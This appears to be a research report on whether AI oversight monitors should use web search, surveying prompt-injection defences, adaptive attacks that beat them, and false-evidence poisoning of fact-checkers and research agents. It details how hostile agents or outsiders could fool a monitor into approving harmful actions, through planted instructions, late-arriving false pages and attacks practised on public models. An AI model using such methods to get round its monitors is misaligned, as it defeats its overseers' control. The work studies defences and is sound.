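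Auto mode can often check whether the user authorised an action instead of checking a fact. In the library case, it would block the package because the user never asked for it. This doesn't work when the authorisation itself depends on a fact. If the user writes, "Replace the library if its maintainers have withdrawn it," the monitor can't determine from the instruction alone whether the replacement is authorised.

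### What an AI judge gained from web search

Findeis and colleagues at Apple and the University of Cambridge ran an experiment that comes close to testing a monitor on questions of fact. They had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual answers to each prompt, then inserted errors into one by hand. An AI judge had to pick the better answer, so guessing would score about 50%.

Findeis and colleagues' searching judge checks each answer claim by claim, using a version of SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a method Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense on its own before searching. The original also skips claims irrelevant to the question, but Findeis and colleagues dropped that check because they wanted every false statement to count.

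With a simple prompt that asked for the better text, GPT-4o agreed with the correct label 63% of the time. Adding search raised this to 81%. The researchers also tried a longer prompt, ArenaHard, which has the model write its own answer first and compare the others with it. With this prompt, the model scored 78% without search and 80% with it. Changing the prompt therefore gained 15 percentage points without search, and adding search gained only two more.

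However, the two searching judges were almost the same system. Findeis and colleagues reused the same searches and final decisions for both, and went back to the original prompt only when no tool seemed useful, which happened for at most 2.2% of pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4o would do with both the longer prompt and the search results. The judges may also have had little room to improve beyond 80%, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the unaltered answers too, and some of them probably contained errors of their own. Excluding ties, human annotators agreed with the labels about 77% of the time.

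GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would have more knowledge. A more important limitation is that the researchers didn't choose facts from after its training. The judge could probably have answered many of the questions from memory. The longer prompt may have helped by getting it to try to recall the answers, but no prompt can make a model recall events from after its knowledge cutoff.

The researchers also acknowledge that the model's own judgment is the only check on the web results. Nobody planted false pages for the judge to find, so the 80% and 81% figures come from searches of the ordinary web.

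### Stale and missing knowledge

If search mainly fills gaps in a judge's knowledge, it should help most where those gaps are largest. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) tested this with a judge that searches in several rounds. After each round, the judge summarises what it found and notes what is still missing to guide its next query.

The FreshQA question set tests for outdated knowledge, while TriviaQA mostly asks about settled facts. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers, search raised its accuracy on FreshQA from 59% to 78% but left it at 86% on TriviaQA. With search, a Gemini 1.5 Pro judge checking the same answers improved from 68% to 81% on FreshQA and fell from 81% to 80% on TriviaQA. Each sample had only 300 questions, and GPT-4 labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference.

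Judges that couldn't search tended to accept wrong answers, an error that would make a monitor miss harmful actions. They accepted outdated answers, and sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly themselves. Search helped with the second kind of error too, even though the judges already knew the right answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, search raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human annotators from 0.38 to 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

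The same researchers got similar results with newer models in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). They gave four small open models three search results per question, and accuracy rose in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. Qwen3-8B improved from 44% to 88% on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B improved only from 78% to 82% when it judged answers from a larger Llama model. But the question sets date from 2017 to 2022, so the gains come mostly from obscure facts, whereas a monitor would mainly need recent facts.

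Search can also do harm without an attacker. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reports that search made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), which studies when models should use tools, gives examples where a model's answer became less accurate after a search.

### Claims about events after the cutoff

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can judge claims about recent events without looking anything up. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 40 true claims and 240 false ones, all about events after its October 2023 cutoff, and had it rate how believable each was from 1 to 7. It rated a true claim above a false one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the model reported having no factual basis for judging the false claims, it rated true claims only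 0.28 points higher on average. When it knew something about the topic, the gap was 1.27 points.

A better prompt helped here too. When Guo and colleagues added a description of common persuasion techniques, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false, the figure rose from 68% to about 81%.

The briefing may help an offline monitor less than this result suggests. It teaches the model to notice persuasion tactics, but a hostile agent could simply state that the maintainers withdrew the library last Tuesday, just as an honest agent would. The model was also answering as simulated US adults and may behave differently as a judge. Without the reminder, the briefing made Gemini 2.5 Flash doubt true claims more but didn't change its belief in false ones. A monitor that reacted the same way would block more honest agents without catching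 more dishonest ones.

Studies disagree about whether models do worse on claims from after their cutoff. *RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark, reports that models do much worse on recent claims than on claims from before 2024. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports the opposite for GPT-4o, which correctly classified 80% of claims from after its cutoff and 73% of claims from before it.

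Part of the explanation may be that recent claims often concern facts that were established earlier. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims that fact-checkers wrote about in late 2025 and found that a model could verify some of them from its training data, because they concerned historical events or established policies. Tests that sort claims by publication date will therefore tend to understate how much a monitor needs to look up.

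A better test would use facts that changed after the model's training cutoff. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which each claim has a reference time, so "Alice is the CEO of Company X" can be true for January 2025 and false a year later. Testers could use such labels to pick out claims that a model would get wrong if it relied on its training data.

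### Rejecting true news

Stale knowledge can also make a model reject something true. In January 2026, hours after the US captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several AI products about the capture. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that two days after the capture, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the error came from how the product decided when to search.

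Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. Gary Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that accurate reports were already online. A Perplexity spokesman told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. This would be a problem in a monitor, because surprising claims are the ones it most needs to look up. If it treats surprise as evidence of deception, it may block an urgent security fix and report an honest agent for lying.

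*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* proposes a rule for deciding when to search. The judge first answers from memory, and software measures how evenly it splits its probability between "true" and "false". If the judge is confident enough, its answer stands. Otherwise it searches and answers again, and if it is still unsure, the case goes to a person. In one test on TriviaQA, with a permitted error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of cases without searching, while the smaller Qwen3-4B settled 9%. A monitor that searches less often also gives attackers fewer chances to mislead it through search results.

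But this rule can't help a judge that is confident and out of date. A model may also be wrong about when its knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by asking models about events with known dates, found that Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023 when its answers suggested late 2024. The overseers' software has today's date, so it would be safer for it to require a lookup whenever the verdict depends on a recent event.

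The researchers set their confidence thresholds using cases with known answers, which lets them bound the error rate on later cases of the same kind. The bound held when they repeated the searches three months later, even though many of the top pages had changed. It might not hold if someone had changed the pages on purpose.

### When searching pays

Let e₀ be the judge's error rate without a lookup, e₁ its error rate with a clean lookup, and e₂ its error rate when someone has contaminated the results. If a share q of lookups is contaminated, the average error rate with search is (1 − q)e₁ + qe₂. Searching reduces errors when this is less than e₀, which means

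q < (e₀ − e₁)/(e₂ − e₁)

This is the earlier comparison of benefits and harms, (1 − q)g > qmc, with measurable error rates in place of g, m and c. It assumes that a clean search helps and that a contaminated search is worse than a clean one.

The experiments above give values for e₀ and e₁. None of them used contaminated search results, so for now the table assumes that e₂ is 0.8, meaning that a contaminated lookup leads to the wrong verdict four times out of five.

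| Judge and task | Source | e₀ | e₁ | Searching pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt, long answers | Findeis and colleagues | 37% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, longer prompt, long answers | Findeis and colleagues | 22% | 20% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, FreshQA | Badshah and colleagues, 2025 | 41% | 22% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Badshah and colleagues, 2026 | 56% | 12% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Badshah and colleagues, 2026 | 22% | 18% | 6% |

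A judge that is often wrong offline can tolerate a lot of contamination, because it would have gotten many of the affected cases wrong anyway. The better a judge does offline, the less it gains from lookups, so for one that already does well, even a few contaminated lookups cancel the benefit. Lowering e₂ to 0.5 raises the threshold for the better-prompted GPT-4o only to about 7%.

A good monitor may still benefit from going online, because the benefit depends on how good it is at the particular question. A strong model may know almost everything about an established library and nothing about last week's announcement, so it could have the 3% threshold for a question about the library and the 65% threshold for one about the announcement.

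### Why the average share misleads

Attackers concentrate on the lookups that could get a harmful action approved. The rule doesn't account for this, because it treats every lookup as equally likely to be contaminated and every error as equally serious.

Suppose the better-prompted judge makes 1,000 lookups and an attacker has contaminated 10 of them, or 1%, which is well below the 3% threshold. Searching looks worthwhile here, because the judge would make about 206 errors with search (198 from clean lookups and 8 from contaminated ones), compared with about 220 without it.

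Now suppose that an ordinary error wastes an hour, while each of the attacker's 10 actions that the judge approves takes 100 hours to repair. Without search, the judge approves about 2 of the 10, and the overseers lose about 440 hours in total. With search, it approves 8, and they lose about 1,000 hours, even though the judge makes fewer errors overall.

If an error on an attacked case costs k times as much as an ordinary one, searching pays only when

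(1 − q)(e₀ − e₁) > qk(e₂ − e₀)

When k is 100, the threshold for the better-prompted judge falls from 3% to about 0.03%, or one lookup in 2,900. For the judge with the simple prompt, it falls from 30% to about 0.4%. Overseers would also need to apply the rule separately to each kind of action, since the share could be low across all lookups but high among package installations.

The offline error rate isn't fixed either. A hostile agent that knows its monitor can't search will justify its actions with claims about recent events, because the monitor can't check them. If the monitor tends to accept such claims, its error rate on attacked cases will be much higher than 22%, and search will compare more favourably. If it blocks everything it can't verify, including genuine updates, it will miss none of these attacks, so adding search can't reduce its misses and may increase them.

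Overseers can't do much about k, and they may never learn q. They have more influence over e₂, because they choose the model and can train it. If the judge erred no more often with contaminated results than it does when it lacks the information, so that e₂ was no higher than e₀, searching would help however many lookups an attacker contaminated.

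## Can a model learn to ignore planted instructions?

If training could make a monitor immune to planted instructions, the monitor could read raw web pages, and its overseers would only have to worry about misleading content.

Published success rates for these attacks range from nearly zero to above 90%. Much of the variation comes from how hard the testers tried and how many attempts they allowed. Most of the tests used agents that carry out tasks, where an attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful, such as sending private data to a stranger. A monitor only gives a verdict, so these figures are indirect evidence of how well it would resist an attack.

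### How developers train resistance

One method ranks instructions by who gave them. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text returned by a tool has no authority. Training gives the model conflicting instructions and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. For a monitor, the overseers' instructions would rank highest, and the agent's request and any web pages would have no authority.

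The bottom of this ranking seems the hardest part to learn. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which a user tried to override higher-priority instructions, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material such as emails and web pages.

A second method marks retrieved text as data and trains the model to read it without following instructions in it. A third trains the model on attacks, rewarding it for continuing its original task. A fixed collection of attacks soon becomes too easy, so OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to write new ones. OpenAI trained this model by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against an opponent that is also learning.

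OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the latest results of this approach. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect attacks, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. But the test uses GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI had trained Astra with the same approach. For its tests of jailbreaks (users' attempts to get harmful help from a model), OpenAI kept some attackers out of training to see whether the resistance carried over. OpenAI mentions no such precaution for the test of indirect attacks.

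### LLMON, a method that marks instructions and data

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) combines marking with training on attacks. Its notation puts every instruction and every piece of data in its own labelled block. A separate execution block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. The model should treat the data as material to read, even when it is worded as a command, and ignore any instruction that the execution block doesn't name. In the library case, the execution block would name the overseers' instruction to assess the change and list the agent's request and the three web pages as data.

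Six reserved tokens mark the edges of the blocks. Ordinary text can't produce these tokens, so an attacker can't write a page that closes its data block and opens an instruction block. The model still has to learn what the blocks mean.

The IBM researchers trained two base versions of the company's Granite 4.1 model, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 4.4 million examples. Some examples surrounded the right instruction with one to three others and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, without changing the correct answer. A model that followed the nearest or most forceful instruction would therefore get the answer wrong. Another 130,000 examples had an instruction planted in the data, which the model had to ignore to answer correctly.

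Five stages of reinforcement learning followed, mostly to improve general abilities. In a final stage, the researchers trained the model on about 1,000 pairs of its own responses to tool results that contained planted instructions, teaching it to prefer the better response in each pair. They put this stage last so that the general training couldn't weaken the model's resistance to such instructions.

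For comparison, the same base models were trained on matching material in an ordinary chat format. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | 3B, ordinary | 3B, LLMON | 8B, ordinary | 8B, LLMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPI: instructions planted in the text of simple language tasks | 100% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| ASB: instructions planted in an agent's tool results | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
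| IBM's own red team: indirect attacks | 97.2% | 15.4% | 99.3% | 20.2% |

The first two rows use published attacks. For the third row, IBM's security team generated variations on a set of starting prompts. Attacks unlike those in the training data worked 21.0% of the time on the smaller model and 24.1% on the larger one, compared with 9.7% and 16.4% for familiar kinds. An attacker aiming at a particular monitor would look for an unfamiliar kind, so the higher figures are a better guide.

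The training had little effect on general ability. The smaller model's average score was unchanged and the larger model's fell by 1.4 points, though its mathematics score fell by 4.5. The markers also make inputs roughly 7% to 15% longer.

To see what the training had changed, the researchers measured how much attention the smaller model gave to each part of its input. At the 28th layer, when several instructions competed, about 87% of the attention on instructions went to the right one, compared with 38% in the ordinary version. In one example traced through every layer, the two versions' attention looked similar for the first 20 layers. LLMON's distinction therefore seems to develop partway through the network, whereas ASIDE's rotation marks data from the first layer. Shbita and colleagues describe the result as learned behaviour and advise against relying on it alone.

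### Detectors that screen text first

Overseers could also put a detector in front of the monitor, usually a small model that reads the retrieved text first and blocks anything that looks like an attack. The detector works with any monitor, without retraining the monitor. Auto mode's probe is a similar detector.

OpenAI's objection that spotting a well-made attack is as hard as spotting a lie applies here too. For example, a page might include a request that projects move to the successor library before Friday. The request is useful news if the old library's maintainers wrote it, but it may be an attack if the successor's anonymous publisher did. A detector that reads only the page can't distinguish the two because the wording is the same. Blocking every such request would also remove the genuine announcements that the monitor was searching for.

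The company has had more success with training. In most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of, the attacker tried to get private information out of a conversation and failed because the model refused.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared detectors with the simpler defence of giving the agent stricter instructions in its own prompt. They planted instructions in the files, settings and terminal output that agents encounter during long programming and administration tasks. Across 19 models, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. On a subset chosen because attacks on it often worked, about 44% still succeeded when a guard model screened for them. The stricter instructions reduced the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then did worse at their ordinary work. The guard models were built to catch unsafe chat messages,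 so a detector designed for planted instructions might do better.

More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting planted instructions. The correlation between models' scores on a general knowledge test and attack success rates was only −0.28, which is weak support for the claim that overseers can make a monitor safe by choosing a stronger model.

### When the attacker adapts

Nguyen and colleagues planted attacks from a set of templates, as most tests do, so their results are weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who has studied it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against planted instructions, jailbreaks or both. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

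In every attack, the attacker repeatedly tried several candidate texts on the defended system, scored the responses, and used the scores to write better candidates. The researchers ran this cycle with three kinds of optimisation software and held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Three of the defences show how much the type of test matters:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
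|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks where trusted text ends and untrusted text begins | about 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | about 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model not to obey instructions in data | 2% | 96% |

Detectors did little better. The attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful. The researchers concluded that the detectors couldn't have caught them without blocking much more legitimate text, which supports OpenAI's objection.

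Another defence, MELON, detects planted instructions by running the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from a planted instruction. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this check, and 95% of the time once they knew how it worked.

People were the strongest attackers. The human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of a selected group of scenarios, while the search software succeeded in 69% of them.

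MetaSecAlign gives reason for caution about LLMON, because both train a model to treat marked text as data. LLMON's reserved tokens block one route that attackers used against earlier methods of this kind. But nobody has yet reported an attack designed to beat LLMON, so its 0.02% may be as fragile as MetaSecAlign's 2%.

These results show that a determined attacker can beat the defences, but they don't show how often real attackers would succeed. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and their attack software received feedback from the system it was attacking. A stranger who posts a web page gets much less feedback, but a hostile supervised agent receives all the monitor's verdicts, and Auto-review's denials also include a reason. If the monitor is a public model, an outsider can test attacks on the same model in private and publish only the text that works best.

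Since that study, developers have moved closer to its advice in how they train models. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training produced real robustness only when it included a search for new attacks as the model improved. GPT-Red applies a similar idea to language models. But Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition with staff from several AI companies and the British and American government institutes, and attackers still succeeded against every model. Nguyen and colleagues report that the competition involved 13 models, 41 scenarios and more than 8,000 successful attacks.

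### The latest system cards

Developers now publish injection test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test included. The card also cautions that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some settings.

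When Opus 5 was released in July, it had the best results of any model on a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, its predecessor, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company.

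For Astra, OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, also on a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported only 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two companies evidently didn't run the same test, and their results don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. The attacks, the safeguards or the version of the model may have differed.

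OpenAI's figure is also an estimate, based on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from competitions held earlier in 2026. Attackers wrote them before Astra's release, so the set is fixed, though demanding.

Opus 4.8's results suggest how much an attacker's ability to adapt can matter. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker, using another Gray Swan tool, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. The tasks also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

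The setting can make an even larger difference. When Anthropic tested the earlier Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced that second figure to 57.1%. A monitor that reads search results as plain text may be more like the coding agent, but nobody has published the equivalent figure for one.

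Prompt injections have since failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios of a web browser test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, 0 out of 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit may not hold in practice, because real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

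### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If one search returns ten pages and the attacker wrote all of them, that search gives the attacker ten attempts.

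Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The model evidently resisted some attacks repeatedly, while others worked fairly quickly.

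A low average success rate can therefore hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers try 1,000 hostile pages on a monitor and 0.2% of the attempts succeed. Every page might work once in 500 readings, or two pages might work every time and the other 998 never. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the two pages can use it whenever they like, and a second copy of the monitor would have the same weakness.

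A benchmark usually reports the average success rate of the attack pages it tests. An attacker who can practise first will publish the page with the highest success rate, so overseers need to know that maximum. Testing can only give a lower bound for it, because someone may later write a more effective page.

### Models that judge

In one respect, an attack on a monitor has an easier goal than an attack on an agent. To make an agent steal data, a planted instruction usually has to cause a particular sequence of actions, each of which may look suspicious. A monitor's normal output is a verdict, so the attacker only needs it to choose "approve" when it should choose "block".

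In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 works on the security of AI judges, selected from 863 they screened, and concluded that AI judges have significant vulnerabilities. One of the attacks, published by Shi and colleagues in 2024, uses a planted instruction to make a judge prefer the answer the attacker has chosen.

The survey describes a judge's input as the samples to evaluate plus a context, such as the instructions and the marking criteria. A monitor that searches the web also receives evidence written by strangers. Attacks like Shi and colleagues' most closely resemble a hostile agent putting text in its own request, so they don't show how well the same trick would work from a web page. Keeping the monitor offline wouldn't stop an agent from putting text in its request.

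Nasr and colleagues encountered the same weakness in their own research. AI judges often score tests of this kind, but attackers can fool them too, so the researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues likewise found, in *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols*, that text a trusted monitor reads can steer its verdict. Auto-review's 99.3% result doesn't contradict this, because that test didn't target the reviewer.

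One test of Astra comes closer to a monitor's decision. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, such as by approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. This result is more impressive because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this kind of failure, but the models were still agents doing a task rather than monitors giving a verdict.

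### How low the rate has to be

The previous section's error rates can be used to estimate how much resistance a monitor needs. Let s be the chance that a planted instruction determines the verdict. Assume that the verdict is then always wrong, and that a monitor which resists the instruction does as well as it would with clean results. Its error rate on contaminated lookups is then

e₂ = s + (1 − s)e₁

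Requiring e₂ to be no higher than e₀, so that contamination can't make searching worse than staying offline, gives

s ≤ (e₀ − e₁)/(1 − e₁)

For GPT-4o, the limit is about 22% with the simple prompt and 2.5% with the longer one. If those limits applied to today's models, Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts would meet both, while Astra's 8.5% would meet only the 22% limit. An adaptive attack that works 95% of the time would far exceed both.

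The limits also assume that the offline monitor makes as many mistakes on attacked cases as on others. For a monitor that blocks everything it can't verify, e₀ is zero on attacked cases, so even a rare successful injection makes searching worse than not searching.

Which value of s to use depends on the attacker. If the attacker scatters planted instructions across the web to target any agent that reads them, the average success rate is a reasonable estimate, and the best current models appear to resist nearly all such attempts. Overseers could reasonably let a monitor read raw pages when it checks a change that they can easily undo. If the attacker wants one particular package approved and has practised against the same model, s should be the success rate of their best page. No published test establishes a low upper bound on that rate, so when a single wrong approval could do lasting damage,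 overseers still need a defence that works even if the model follows the planted instructions.

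## Does misleading content work without any planted instruction?

In experiments so far, false pages have often misled models even without planted instructions. In tests of automated fact-checkers, false evidence usually changed more verdicts than planted commands did. Training monitors to ignore planted instructions would therefore probably leave much of the problem unsolved.

### False evidence compared with commands

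An automated fact-checker takes a claim, searches for evidence and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". It is probably the existing system most similar to a monitor that searches the web, since checking whether maintainers have withdrawn a library is a small fact-checking task.

*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked two fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, which investigate a claim in smaller steps and search for evidence on each. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini and searched a fixed collection averaging about 820 pieces of web evidence per claim. For each system, the researchers kept only the claims it had judged correctly, about 270, and planted text in the collection to reverse the verdicts.

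| Planted text | Amount, relative to the genuine evidence | DEFAME verdicts reversed | InFact verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 1% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| False evidence | 1% | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| Commands | 8% | 21.2% | 13.9% |
| False evidence | 8% | 63.6% | 59.9% |

At the 1% level, the attacker planted about eight short texts per claim. Only about a quarter of the evidence InFact then retrieved was planted, but InFact still reversed its verdict on nearly half the claims, so retrieving mostly genuine evidence evidently doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

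The comparison somewhat favours the false evidence. He and colleagues tailored that evidence to each claim, while their commands all followed one simple template, and the search tools retrieved the commands less often. More skilful commands might have worked better.

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with 11 models and four sets of claims, covering general knowledge, science, climate and health. The researchers planted one to five passages per claim, less than one in a million of the passages in the collections, and reported that 86% of the attacks reversed the verdict on average. The tiny share is less impressive than it sounds, because a model reads only the passages that the search returns. The 86% seems to come from tests in which the attacker planted five passages and the model read five, which could leave no genuine evidence.

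A harder test gave each model ten passages, at most five of them planted by the attacker. The attacks reversed about 80% of verdicts by open models, 67% by reasoning models and 65% by commercial ones. When only one of the ten passages was planted, GPT-4o reversed between 21% and 48% of its verdicts, depending on the set of claims. A single planted command reversed between 6% and 18%.

Llama 3.3, an open model, followed commands more often than GPT-4o did. One command reversed 31% to 50% of Llama's verdicts, nearly as many as one false passage did (43% to 58%). GPT-4o resisted most of the commands, but false passages misled it much more often than commands did, so a model that resists commands doesn't seem to resist false content equally well.

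### One false article among thousands

A model can reject a false page if it remembers the truth, but a monitor checking last week's news has no such memory to rely on. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) uses invented news so that models can't rely on memory. It contains four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, including invented laws, companies and court cases. Shah and Ozgur wrote questions about these worlds and discarded any that GPT-5 could answer at least half the time without searching, which left 587.

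Six OpenAI models tried each question ten times with a normal search tool and ten times with one false article at the top of the first set of search results. They could search and read articles for up to 100 rounds.

One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study and called the lower figure a common mistake. The true articles were available in both conditions.

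| Model | Correct with normal search | Correct with one false article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly in either condition, so their results can't be used to measure the effect of the false article.

The models barely investigated further when they met the false article. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and readings per question with it, compared with 6.45 without it. More reading didn't always help. In some attempts at the question about the fine, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million. The instructions had told every model to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible, so such general advice wasn't enough.

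The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and it stayed high as their accuracy fell. In one attempt, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and gave the wrong fine with 90% confidence. If a monitor sends cases to a person only when its confidence is low, it may not send the ones it got wrong because of a false page.

People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, which shows that the available evidence was good enough to find the right answers. The result is weaker evidence that people are better than models at this task, because the sample contained only 50 questions from one world and the participants were explicitly warned that some articles might be plausible but false. Each question also came up twice, once in each condition, so some participants may have remembered the answer.

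GPT-5's error rate with the false article was about 82%, close to the 80% used for contaminated lookups in the earlier break-even calculation. A monitor choosing between "approve" and "block" might do better, because even a guess would often be right. But the calculation of how much resistance a monitor needs relies on the assumption that a monitor that ignores a planted instruction will do as well as it would with clean results. That assumption fails if the page also contains a convincing falsehood.

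### Where and when the false page appears

A later experiment suggests that having the monitor give less weight to the first result would achieve little, despite the danger of the top position.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source deep research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. They ran each agent with three models on 100 research tasks. For each task, they made up a false conclusion and generated documents supporting it. In one case, the documents described an invented new feature in a chemistry program that would supposedly solve the user's problem. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

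No reports endorsed the false conclusions without planted documents, but 54.7% did with one. Using two to five documents raised the average only slightly, to between 58% and 61%. A monitor is therefore not much safer when only one page supports a claim, unless it has a firm rule requiring a second.

The researchers then moved the false documents within a list of search results. The share of misled reports was 66.2% with the documents at the front, 65.5% with them spread through the list and 64.5% with them at the back.

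This doesn't necessarily conflict with *Synthetic Web*, because Shah and Ozgur tested their false article only at the top of the results and compared that with having no false article. Their experiment shows that one false top result can be enough to mislead a model, but not how much of the harm came from its position. They hypothesize that models rely too heavily on the first result.

Zhu and colleagues varied the position only of documents that were already relevant enough to appear in the results, so their experiment can't show what happens to a page in fortieth place, which an agent would probably never see. Their finding may also not apply to every agent. A deep research agent collects many sources, while a model that opens only one article will presumably open the first. Together, the experiments suggest that an attacker needs to get a page into the results the monitor reads, and that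 tenth place may be nearly as good as first.

Timing mattered much more. The share of reports that adopted the false documents' conclusion was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared during later research, and 85.5% when they appeared in the last search before the agent wrote its report. The documents in that last search were at the end of the results, which is further evidence that a low position offers little protection.

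A likely explanation is that an agent that encounters a false claim early may find better information before it finishes. WebThinker, which breaks its research into smaller questions and condenses what it finds, adopted 27.7% of the early false claims, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. That advantage disappeared when the misleading documents arrived just before the agents wrote their reports.

A monitor that runs one quick search reads everything just before giving its verdict, so the 85.5% figure may be a better guide to its behaviour than the lower figures. Overseers could require the monitor to search again whenever a page would decide its verdict. The monitor would also need to use that search to challenge the page, since GPT-5 sometimes read the true articles and still relied on the false one.

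### What makes a false page convincing

Zhu and colleagues also varied the supposed publisher of each document, while instructing the model that wrote the documents to keep their quality the same. On average, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the publisher sounded highly authoritative, 57.7% when it sounded moderately authoritative and 46.2% when it was something like an enthusiasts' forum. The publisher made more difference to Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 54%, 46% and 8% of reports, respectively. However, the researchers had to give it the documents as local files, which it may treat differently from pages it finds online.

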